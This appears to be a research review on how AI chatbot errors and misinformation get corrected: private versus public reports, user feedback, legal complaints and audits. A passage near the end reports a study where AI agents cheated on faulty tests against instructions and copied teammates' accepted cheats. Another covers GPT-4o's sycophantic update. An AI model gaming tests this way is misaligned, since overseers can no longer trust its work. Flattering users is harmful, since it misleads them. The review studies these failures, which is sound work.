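*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies with contrasting results on how long the effects of fact-checks last. Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found that beliefs were still more accurate two weeks later. Carey and colleagues (2022) tested fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada and found that the effects disappeared within weeks.

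These results conflict less than they seem to. An effect can shrink a lot and still be detectable in a large enough sample, so "still present" and "gone" may describe similar declines. The topics also differed. Claims about COVID-19 circulated widely during the pandemic, so people probably saw them again between the correction and the retest, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. Testing these explanations would require giving the same fact-checks to two groups, only one of which sees the claim again, and retesting both after the same interval.

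Forgetting is another explanation, and it has direct support. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed 351 Americans a mix of true and false headlines, then corrected some of the false ones. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy before the corrections, immediately after them and again a week later. They also said whether they remembered a correction. The more people forgot that the false headlines had been corrected, the more their belief in those headlines rose again over the week.

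Wahlheim and colleagues describe a similar result from Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who retested people after a month. Belief in false statements moved back towards its original level among people who didn't remember the corrections.

In a pilot experiment, Wahlheim and colleagues found that people remembered a correction best if it showed both the false detail and the true one, less well if it showed only the true detail, and least well if it only repeated the false detail and labeled it wrong. Corrections with both details also stayed on screen twice as long, which may explain part of their advantage. A reply that says only "Grok is wrong" resembles the least memorable kind.

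A public correction that stays attached to the error can remind people who return to the post. Most readers probably never return, so they have to rely on memory. A follow-up notice could give recipients a second reminder.

### Does repeating a false claim make things worse?

A correction usually has to mention the false claim, and familiar statements tend to seem truer than new ones. Psychologists therefore worried that a correction might leave people believing a claim more than before, which they call the familiarity backfire effect. The evidence is now mostly against it. Wahlheim and colleagues cite four studies that looked for the effect under suitable conditions and didn't find it. In the experiment with a one-month retest, belief returned towards its original level but never rose above it.

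Repeating a false claim while correcting it may even make the correction more effective. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, found that a retracted claim had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded people of it, possibly because the reminder let them see exactly which part of their earlier understanding was wrong. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* cites research suggesting that fact-checks very rarely increase belief in the claims they correct.

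Repeating a false claim still carries some risk. Wahlheim and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and colleagues in which false headlines later seemed more accurate to people who had seen them repeated, even with a label marking them as false, and this may be because readers remember the headline but forget the label.

People who never saw the original claim might also pick it up from the correction. Laurent and colleagues discuss two versions of the warehouse experiment in which Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) told the control group that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. The control group mentioned paint and gas as often as the people who had first read the false claim. Connor Desai and Reimers took this to mean that the correction had introduced the idea to the control group. Laurent and colleagues point out that the result could also mean that the correction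 had worked completely in the other group.

If a correction can introduce people to a false claim, a public notice from xAI is riskier than a note under Grok's answer, because it would also reach many people who had never seen the mistake. People who read the note already have the answer in front of them.

### Corrections from a chatbot

Jaidka and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which an AI made the corrections. The main results come from about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, who judged genuine photographs with misleading captions. One example was a picture of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky, captioned as a meeting with New Zealand's prime minister. One group received no correction. The others received links to sources, a written explanation, or a conversation with a chatbot that asked questions about the picture and its source before giving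 a verdict.

Participants then rated how true and how fake the claims seemed. About a week later, they gave a different set of ratings without any help. The table shows the immediate gain in discernment and how each group's score changed over the week compared with the control group's.

| Type of correction | Immediate gain (d) | Change over the next week (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
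| Links | 0.019 | +0.017 |
| Written explanation | 0.042 | −0.014 |
| Chatbot | 0.097 | −0.100 |

Only the chatbot's immediate gain was statistically significant, and it was small, at about 0.07 points on the scale. A fall of 0.10 would have erased it. The fall wasn't quite significant (p = 0.09), and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. The results show no lasting benefit from the chatbot, but they don't establish that it left people worse off.

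All three types of correction immediately reduced people's willingness to share false claims, but only slightly (d of about −0.12). Onlookers who read a Community Note or someone else's exchange with Grok are probably most like the participants who read the written explanation, whose discernment didn't improve significantly even at first.

The follow-up included both claims that participants had seen before and new ones, so it tested whether people remembered a particular correction and whether they had learned to check claims for themselves. The chatbot group's scores fell by similar amounts on old and new claims in India, but only on old claims in Singapore.

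In the United States, all three corrected groups improved on old claims relative to the control group. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to practice, but practice should have helped the control group too, so some benefit of the corrections may have lasted in that country.

Pictures can make false claims harder to correct. Jaidka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hameleers and colleagues in which people found false claims more credible with an image than as text alone. A written rebuttal made the claims less credible, but those with an image remained more credible than those without. That matters for public AI assistants because users often ask them to verify photographs and videos.

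*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about learning. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average while they had the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at recognising fakes.

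All 67 participants used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether their performance would also have declined without it, for example because they lost interest. The unaided tests included some items from an earlier phase, but Rani and colleagues excluded these from their analysis. The study therefore measures people's skill with new items but not how long they remembered what the chatbot had told them about old ones.

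This distinction helps reconcile the study with a more encouraging experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Rani and colleagues describe. Participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and an AI replied with evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief fell by 22%, a reduction Rani and colleagues call durable. An AI can apparently change someone's mind about a particular claim for some time without teaching them to recognise other false claims.

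People who watch a public exchange don't get replies to their own doubts, so the lasting change that Costello and colleagues achieved may be hard to reproduce in them.

### When the false statement stays up

A chatbot's wrong answer from yesterday stays posted even if the chatbot answers the same question correctly today. The same happens when people change their minds but leave an old post up. Liu's November 2026 simulation examines how such leftover statements can sustain one another. Its agents accuse somebody on partial evidence and later receive fuller evidence. The simulation is a mathematical model and uses no human data.

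Each simulated community is a ring, so every agent has two neighbours. In each round, an agent condemns the accused person (+1), stays neutral (0) or questions the accusation (−1). In the main version of the model, Liu gives each option a value:

value = stance × (2 × private judgement − 1 + 2 × neighbours' average stance) − cost of speaking

Private judgement runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents who think worse of the accused. The penalty doesn't apply to neutral agents. Agents usually choose the option with the highest value.

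The next table applies Liu's equations to an agent that has privately rejected its original accusation. The agent has a private judgement of 0.25 and a speaking cost of 0.1, and in each round it has an even chance of being able to revise the accusation.

| What the two neighbours appear to think | Chance that the agent condemns | Chance that it amends its accusation this round |
|---|---|---|
| Both condemn | 99% | 0.7% |
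| One condemns and one is neutral | 74% | 13% |
| Both are neutral | 4% | 48% |

The agent almost never withdraws an accusation it no longer believes while both neighbours appear to support the accusation. Liu's comparison depends on whether agents judge that support by their neighbours' current statements or by the record. A neighbour who now makes neutral statements but hasn't amended an old accusation counts as neutral if agents go by current statements. If they go by the record, that neighbour still counts as an accuser and continues to discourage others from amending their own accusations.

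After 24 rounds, the share of privately rejected accusations still unamended was on average 19.44 percentage points higher when agents responded to the record. The average covers the 50 of the 128 simulated communities that contained such accusations. Without influence from neighbours, agents amended all such accusations within the 24 rounds.

The difference disappears when every agent reviews its old accusation in every round, because its current statement then also becomes its recorded stance. Neighbours therefore see the same thing in both versions and make the same choices. Even so, 26.83% of the accusations remained unamended in both versions, because agents still followed their neighbours. The difference grew as agents reviewed the record less often, from 12 points when they had a 75% chance of reviewing it in each round to about 31 points when they had a 25% chance.

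The result also depends on how long the simulation runs and how much attention old statements receive. In a longer simulation of 96 rounds, the difference was only 4 points. When Liu made old statements lose influence quickly, the difference reversed, and agents who responded to the record amended more of their accusations. This happened partly because the change weakened social pressure overall. When Liu kept the total pressure constant, there was no clear difference.

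The 19-point figure can't be used to estimate how long Grok's mistakes stay up, because approval from neighbours isn't what keeps a chatbot's wrong answer online. Liu also measured whether authors amended their statements, not what onlookers believed. The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Researchers could take known errors by Grok and check whether the original replies remain uncorrected after Grok has begun to answer the same question correctly.

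## Which gets the AI itself fixed, a private report or a public one?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies fix an AI's mistake faster after a private report or a public one. A private report can give the company the whole conversation, but few users send one, and the major AI companies don't promise to act on it. The best evidence for publicity is a 2019 study of face-analysis software, in which products from companies named in an earlier audit made far fewer errors than products from two companies the audit had left out. Other companies' chatbots can also find a published correction when they search the web, but they can't find a private report.

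### What happens after a thumbs-down

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when a user presses "Bad response" under one of Gemini's answers, Google collects the rating and context that can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any uploaded files. It does this even if the user has switched off the setting that saves chats. If reviewers read any of this material, Google keeps that material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

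Google's reviewers also read some chats that nobody has reported. They judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic collect similar material. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user rates an answer, the company may train its models on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its business products, says that the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the user's and customer's IDs before using the conversation for research, analysis or training. Its rule for consumer products is almost the same.

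People may read a conversation even if nobody has rated it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes a project, first reported by 404 Media, in which OpenAI pays contractors to read chats and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. The report doesn't link the project to thumbs-down ratings, so it isn't evidence that anyone reads those in particular.

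None of these documents promises that anyone will check the reported answer, correct it or tell the user what happened. Separating a report from the user's account protects privacy, but it probably makes it harder for the company to reply. The user's only way to find out whether the report worked may be to ask the question again.

### Why correcting a chatbot rarely helps the next user

A chatbot's answers depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it receives with each request. When a user writes "that's wrong", the objection is added to the text for the next reply in that conversation, but the parameters stay the same. Someone else who asks the same question starts a new conversation without the objection and may get the original mistake.

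Some chatbots can remember earlier conversations, but they normally use this memory only with the same user. Gemini, for example, can use a person's past chats to personalise its answers. Someone who corrects it may therefore see a better answer the next day and wrongly conclude that the company has fixed the problem for everyone.

To fix a mistake for everyone, the maker has to change something that all users' conversations share. The main options differ in speed and in what else they affect.

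| Repair | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks certain questions or words | Can block correct answers too |
| Changed instruction | Adds to or rewrites the system prompt | The model may follow it inconsistently |
| Retrieval | Supplies search results or other sources along with the question | The search may miss the right source, or the model may misread it |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the model | Removes the newer version's improvements as well |
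| Further training | Changes the parameters using ratings or corrected answers | Takes longer and can alter unrelated answers |

Filters can be crude. In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery that he had actually helped expose. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This blocked true answers about him as well as the false story, and it gave people who had already read the story no reason to doubt it.

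### Few users give feedback, and much of it is noisy

Ratings are rare on every product with available figures. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese AI assistant, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people gave Meta's chatbot. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers an AI tool that comments on research papers.

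| Product | Type of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI assistant | Dislike | 65 times in 40,000 sessions (0.16%) |
| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | About 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) |
| AI paper reviewer | Like or dislike | 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%) |

These rates cover feedback given for any reason. The share of false answers that users report could be higher, because a mistake is a good reason to complain, or lower, because many users don't notice it. If a thousand people each had a session containing the same false answer and disliked it at the Chinese assistant's average rate, the company would receive one or two reports.

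Users show dissatisfaction in other ways much more often. In the 40,000 sessions that Hong and colleagues sampled, users typed complaints 199 times, about three times as often as they pressed the dislike button. They also repeated or rephrased a question more than 15,000 times. A company can search its logs for such behaviour, but it can't tell from a repeated question whether the first answer was false, unclear or merely too long.

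Explicit ratings are ambiguous too. Verbosity was the most common fault in the negative examples that Hong and colleagues collected. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 71% of the paper reviewer's disliked comments were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. Of these, only the false alarms were clearly mistakes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers other reasons for negative feedback, such as a badly written question or a chatbot's refusal to answer, and concludes that such feedback is a noisy signal for training.

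AI models can't yet reliably sort through it all. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models conversations that users had liked or disliked. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, recognised 89.1% of the liked conversations but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. The test measured whether a model could predict a user's reaction, so it is weak evidence of how well these models would detect false answers.

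### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic

Using ratings as training data can also introduce new problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

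During this stage of training, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up may reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

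Some expert testers warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released it because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. In its first public account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

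OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It says it had been monitoring usage and user feedback over the weekend. Users were also complaining publicly, and on Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on X. The private and public signals came at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which prompted the repair.

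Meta ran into a related problem when Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive a love reaction, then used its predictions as one of several rewards for training a chatbot. In a live test, the version that gave these predictions the most weight received 28% more love reactions. But heavy optimisation also taught the chatbot to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The prediction model also sometimes penalised justified refusals. A thumbs-down can still help find errors, but somebody has to check why the user pressed it before treating it as a correction.

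### Legal requests to correct an answer

People in the European Union have a stronger private option when an AI says something false about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct or erase false data. Google accepts these requests through its help centre and a "Report legal issue" option under Gemini's answers. OpenAI offers a form for removing personal data. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expects the form to limit the damage without solving the underlying problem.

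The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this right in two complaints about ChatGPT. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) confirmed that he was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block questions containing his name, but ChatGPT would then withhold everything else about him too.

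Austria's regulator tried to arrange a settlement and later decided that the case wasn't its responsibility alone. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

The second complaint involved a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who wasn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his home town and the correct number of sons. noyb (2025) says that when Holmen complained to OpenAI, the company sent him a standard reply that didn't address his request.

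In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and restrict its use of Holmen's data during the investigation. It also suggested a fine. By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, according to an AFP report in Dawn (2025). OpenAI had added web search for all users, so the improvement isn't evidence that the company acted on his complaint. noyb said the false information was still in the system.

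The Irish regulator now leads this case as well. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. It is also legally unsettled whether every statement a chatbot invents about an identifiable person counts as personal data, a question Jansen raises in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. If some don't, the right to correction may not apply to them.

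One heading in the complaint asks for OpenAI to notify "all the recipients of the output", which could include people who had already read the story, but the request under it is only for the temporary restriction. The GDPR requires a company that corrects personal data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It's unclear whether other ChatGPT users would count as recipients, or whether anyone except Holmen had received the story before he made it public.

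Defamation claims haven't proved a reliable way to get AI mistakes corrected either. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised the accusation was invented and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI without first asking for a correction. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because the only person known to have read the claim hadn't believed it.

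In another case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. He contacted Meta, but found the chatbot still making false claims about him months later, and sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, then apologised publicly and admitted that Meta's earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The public apology may have reached some people who had seen the accusation, but neither Meta nor OpenAI is known to have notified readers individually in these disputes.

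### Does public naming lead to repairs?

The strongest evidence comes from AI systems that analyse faces. In February 2018 an audit called *Gender Shades* named three companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs of politicians, added two companies, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table shows each system's error rate for darker-skinned women.

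| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved substantially, and by August 2018 each had a lower error rate than Amazon or Kairos, which the audit had not covered. Without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much those two had improved. The three named companies had also received their results before the audit came out. The comparison is therefore evidence that a private warning followed by publicity works better than no audit at all, but it can't show what the private warning would have achieved alone.

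Companies can also improve on a published test without improving as much elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini reused the original photographs to make the results comparable, so they couldn't rule this out. Their results are even harder to apply to a false answer about one person or event, because a company can fix that answer and leave similar mistakes untouched.

NewsGuard's audits of chatbots are a weaker test. The company used to publish monthly results for ten leading chatbots without saying which result was whose. In September 2025 it published each chatbot's results by name for the first time. Overall, the chatbots had repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Individual rates ranged from 10% to about 57%.

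The increase doesn't prove that anonymous results failed to motivate the companies. Over the same year, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. Any later improvement would be equally hard to attribute to naming, since NewsGuard named all ten chatbots at once and left no comparison group.

### Grok's false ballot deadlines

A 2024 dispute shows why the order of events matters. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race on 21 July, Grok was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that the Democrats could no longer replace him there. All nine states still allowed changes. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but screenshots of its answer reached millions of people, according to a letter published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State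 (2024).

Officials first reported Grok's error to X privately. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reports that Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, described X's response as a shoulder shrug. The Decoder (2024) quotes him calling the company dismissive and detached. Grok kept repeating the error until 31 July.

Simon and officials from four other states published their letter to Elon Musk on 5 August, five days after the correction, so it can't have caused Grok to stop giving the false deadlines. The officials requested a broader safeguard, which was to direct anyone asking about US elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. X did not respond to AFP's request for comment, according to Space War's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024).

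On 21 August X told Simon's office that it had changed Grok at the officials' request. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* reports that answers to election questions now began with a link to Vote.gov, a government site. The officials had suggested a different site but welcomed the change. The public letter appears to have produced a general safeguard 16 days later, after private contact had failed to get a quick correction. Press attention and the authority of five state officials, which an ordinary user would not have had, may both have contributed.

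The safeguard applied to new questions. When the officials announced it, they did not mention notifying the millions of people who might already have seen the false deadlines.

Cases like this also give a distorted picture of private reporting, because people usually go public after a private report has failed. Suppose users privately report 100 errors and the company fixes 80. The users who reported the other 20 go public, and the company fixes 10 more. An outsider who knows only the public cases would see 20 private reports that failed and 10 public reports that worked, although private reports had worked more often. The errors that become public are also likely to be the most serious or the hardest to fix.

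To test this fairly, researchers could collect harmless mistakes and choose at random which to report privately, which to publicise and which to leave alone. They would then ask the chatbot the same questions from new accounts each week. The unreported group is essential because models change so often that some mistakes disappear without anybody reporting them.

### When the private report should come first

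Publicity can help people misuse an AI. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Announcing the method immediately would have let others extract personal data before OpenAI could respond.

Security researchers call this approach coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, then publishes the details once the company repairs it or an agreed deadline passes. Without a deadline for publication, the company could postpone the repair indefinitely.

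In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting this system to AI. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who investigate them in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. Someone who finds a flaw in one company's model may now have to work out which other companies' models share it and contact each company separately.

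The argument for waiting is much weaker when an AI gives an ordinary false answer. Knowing that Grok had the wrong ballot deadlines gave nobody a dangerous new ability, and each day without a public correction left more voters misinformed. In such cases, a reporter can correct the answer publicly and send the company the details at the same time.

False accusations about private individuals are harder to handle, because publicity spreads the accusation along with the denial. Holmen worried that people in his community might see ChatGPT's story about him. Letting noyb publish his complaint put pressure on OpenAI, but it also brought the story to many people who had never heard it. He chose to accept that, but a stranger who posted a screenshot of the answer would be spreading the story without his consent.

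### When the reader is another AI

Full Fact's reporters found that chatbots that search the web can pick up published corrections, although some errors persisted. If several chatbots make the same mistake, one published correction could help all of them, whereas only the company that receives a private report can use it.

The correction still has to appear in the search results, and the chatbot has to connect it to the right claim. Scientific retractions show how this can fail. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, to assess 217 academic articles that had been retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned the retraction or the relevant errors. The model ran without web search, so current chatbots may do better, but a correction published separately from the original is easy to miss.

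AI systems may also have fewer public corrections to learn from in the future. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, anyone can point out a mistake, and later readers can see the objection. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar forums where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. The decline wasn't limited to poor or repetitive posts.

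Many of those questions presumably moved to private chats, where other programmers and rival AI systems can't read the corrections. Questions to Grok on X at least leave a public record, though that record includes Grok's mistakes as well as any corrections.

An AI system may copy something even after seeing that it was rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents working on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass. An agent could report the fault, submit code that failed the test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code designed only to pass.

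In several experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who saw these cheats (59 of 172) went on to cheat. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

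Rejection therefore reduced cheating a good deal, but the rate stayed far above the 7% among agents working alone. One explanation is that the rejected code still showed agents a way to pass the test. Copying a false statement doesn't bring the same reward, so an AI that sees Grok's false answer corrected may have less reason to repeat it. Vaid also measured what agents did, whereas the concern with false answers is what an AI will state as fact.

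Warnings from honest agents worked better when they named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record made almost no difference, so the position or wording of a warning may also matter.

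The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, copied such cheats almost every time. A published correction may therefore be enough for one AI system but have little effect on another that reads it.

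## What does public correction do to the one corrected and to trust in the AI?

People often correct others in private to spare them embarrassment and make them more willing to listen. An AI system can't be embarrassed, so this reason for privacy applies only to the people who share or rely on its answers. Public correction can also reduce trust in whoever made the mistake. In one experiment, readers' beliefs became more accurate after a news outlet retracted a false story, but readers trusted the outlet less. In a small 2026 experiment, users rated a chatbot as more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it. No study appears to have measured how seeing an AI corrected in public changes onlookers' trust in it.

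### The case for correcting people in private

*Online Silence*, a review of why people leave misinformation unchallenged, cites workplace research showing that employees sometimes keep quiet to protect a colleague from embarrassment. In a 2012 study of airline crews by Bienefeld and Grote, which the review describes, captains were reluctant to speak up partly because they feared embarrassing their first officers, even though their silence could put a flight at risk.

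People may listen better to a correction in private because abandoning a claim in front of others can make them look careless or dishonest, which gives them a reason to defend it whatever the evidence. *Re-designing Social Media to Promote User Correction of Misinformation* (Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that onlookers are more open to the correction because they haven't committed themselves to the claim, so the correction doesn't threaten their identity. If so, a public correction can benefit onlookers even though their presence makes it harder for the poster to accept.

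### How people behave after a public correction

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested how people behave after strangers correct them publicly. They identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news and replied to each with a link to a fact-check. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* explains that the replies were polite and hedged, and came from automated accounts that looked human.

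In the next 24 hours, these users retweeted news sources that were about 1% less accurate than before. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and about 3% more toxic in language. The users' original tweets didn't change significantly. The effects were a little larger when the correcting account appeared to share the user's politics, so partisan hostility probably doesn't explain them. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that the correction shifted people's attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment.

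These are small changes in what people shared next, and they don't show whether anyone still believed the original article. Mosleh and colleagues also made every correction in public, so they couldn't compare public and private correction. In other research, Rand and colleagues found that neutral reminders to think about accuracy improved what people shared. But those reminders didn't point out anyone's particular mistake, so privacy may not explain the difference.

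*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* tested the effect of Community Notes over a longer period. It compared 29,049 posts that displayed a note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes the public never saw, and tracked the users who wrote them for four weeks before and after. A user's first displayed note changed the number of posts they wrote by −0.1% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). This agrees with the Twitter experiment, which also found no average change in what people wrote themselves. The study didn't count reposts, where Mosleh and colleagues had found the decline.

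The average may hide a backlash among some accounts. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand, as judged by an AI model, wrote 10.2% more posts after the note. They also appeared to write 8.3% more misleading posts, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The proportion of their posts that were misleading didn't change detectably. These users may have been reacting defiantly, but the researchers couldn't tell whether users had noticed the notes or how they felt about them.

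Concern about reputation can also lead people to withdraw a false claim. In *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, Gao, Zhang and Rui (2025) found that authors were more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with private ones, and that public notes led them to delete posts sooner. They compared posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold for public display with posts whose notes scored just below it, so the posts should otherwise have been similar. The University of Rochester's article on the study reports that verified users were especially quick to delete, and that Rui attributes the deletions mainly to worry about reputation. Authors who delete a post may still believe the claim, but new readers no longer see it.

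Most people who dispute a false post get no answer. He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective or Backfire*, examined about 255,000 replies disputing false tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 34,765 (14%) drew a response. They used GPT-4 to classify the 55,549 responses. About 43% sided with the false claim, 37% with the correction and 20% with neither.

Anyone could respond, so these responses come from onlookers as well as the people corrected. They don't show that the corrections backfired, because those who defended the claim may have believed it all along. Corrections that drew agreement were slightly more polite, linked to credible sources more often, and rejected the claim less explicitly than those that drew defences of it. These are correlations, and polite corrections may simply be more common in calmer threads.

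### A button for private challenges

Gurgun and colleagues tested a design that would let people challenge a Facebook post without exposing themselves or the poster to a public argument. With their "privately challenge" button, only the poster would see the comment and the commenter's name. Everyone else would see only that somebody had commented on whether the post was true.

The researchers showed sketches of the button to 306 Facebook users in the UK and asked how likely they would be to challenge a trivial false claim (chewing gum takes seven years to digest) and a serious one (drinking bleach can cure illnesses). Higher numbers in the table mean that people said they were more likely to respond. The paper describes the scale as having five points in one place and six in another.

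| Participants and claim | Ordinary public comment | Private button |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, trivial claim | 2.48 | 2.77 |
| Everyone, serious claim | 3.56 | 3.42 |
| Usually willing to challenge others, serious claim | 4.29 | 3.71 |
| Usually unwilling, serious claim | 2.84 | 3.14 |

Across all participants, the difference was statistically significant only for the trivial claim. The averages for the serious claim suggest that the button might encourage hesitant people while drawing others away from public comments. Participants rated the button as more comfortable, effective and socially acceptable than the existing design. But they were predicting their own behaviour from a sketch, and nobody tested whether posters would be more willing to accept a private challenge.

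The design would also tell onlookers that somebody had questioned a post without showing them the evidence, so they couldn't judge the objection. Stöckel and colleagues' results suggest that readers treat critical comments as warnings even when the comments are wrong. The notice could therefore lower belief in true and false posts alike.

### Who can lose face when an AI is wrong

Someone who corrects an AI's mistake may be dealing with the AI, a person who posted its answer, and the company that runs it. The case for doing so privately is different for each.

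The AI may defend a wrong answer, as Grok did in the Tehran thread, which can look like a person doubling down. But a chatbot produces that defence from its training and the text it is given, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to respond better to the same objection in a private chat. Moving the exchange there would only hide it from onlookers.

A person who posts an AI's false answer to win an argument can be embarrassed, so the evidence on human corrections applies to them more directly. Unlike someone who wrote a false claim themselves, they can say that the AI misled them. A corrector could make this easier by criticizing only the AI's answer. No study appears to have tested whether people back down more readily when they can blame an AI. Someone who only asked Grok whether a post was true has less reason to be embarrassed, because they never endorsed the answer.

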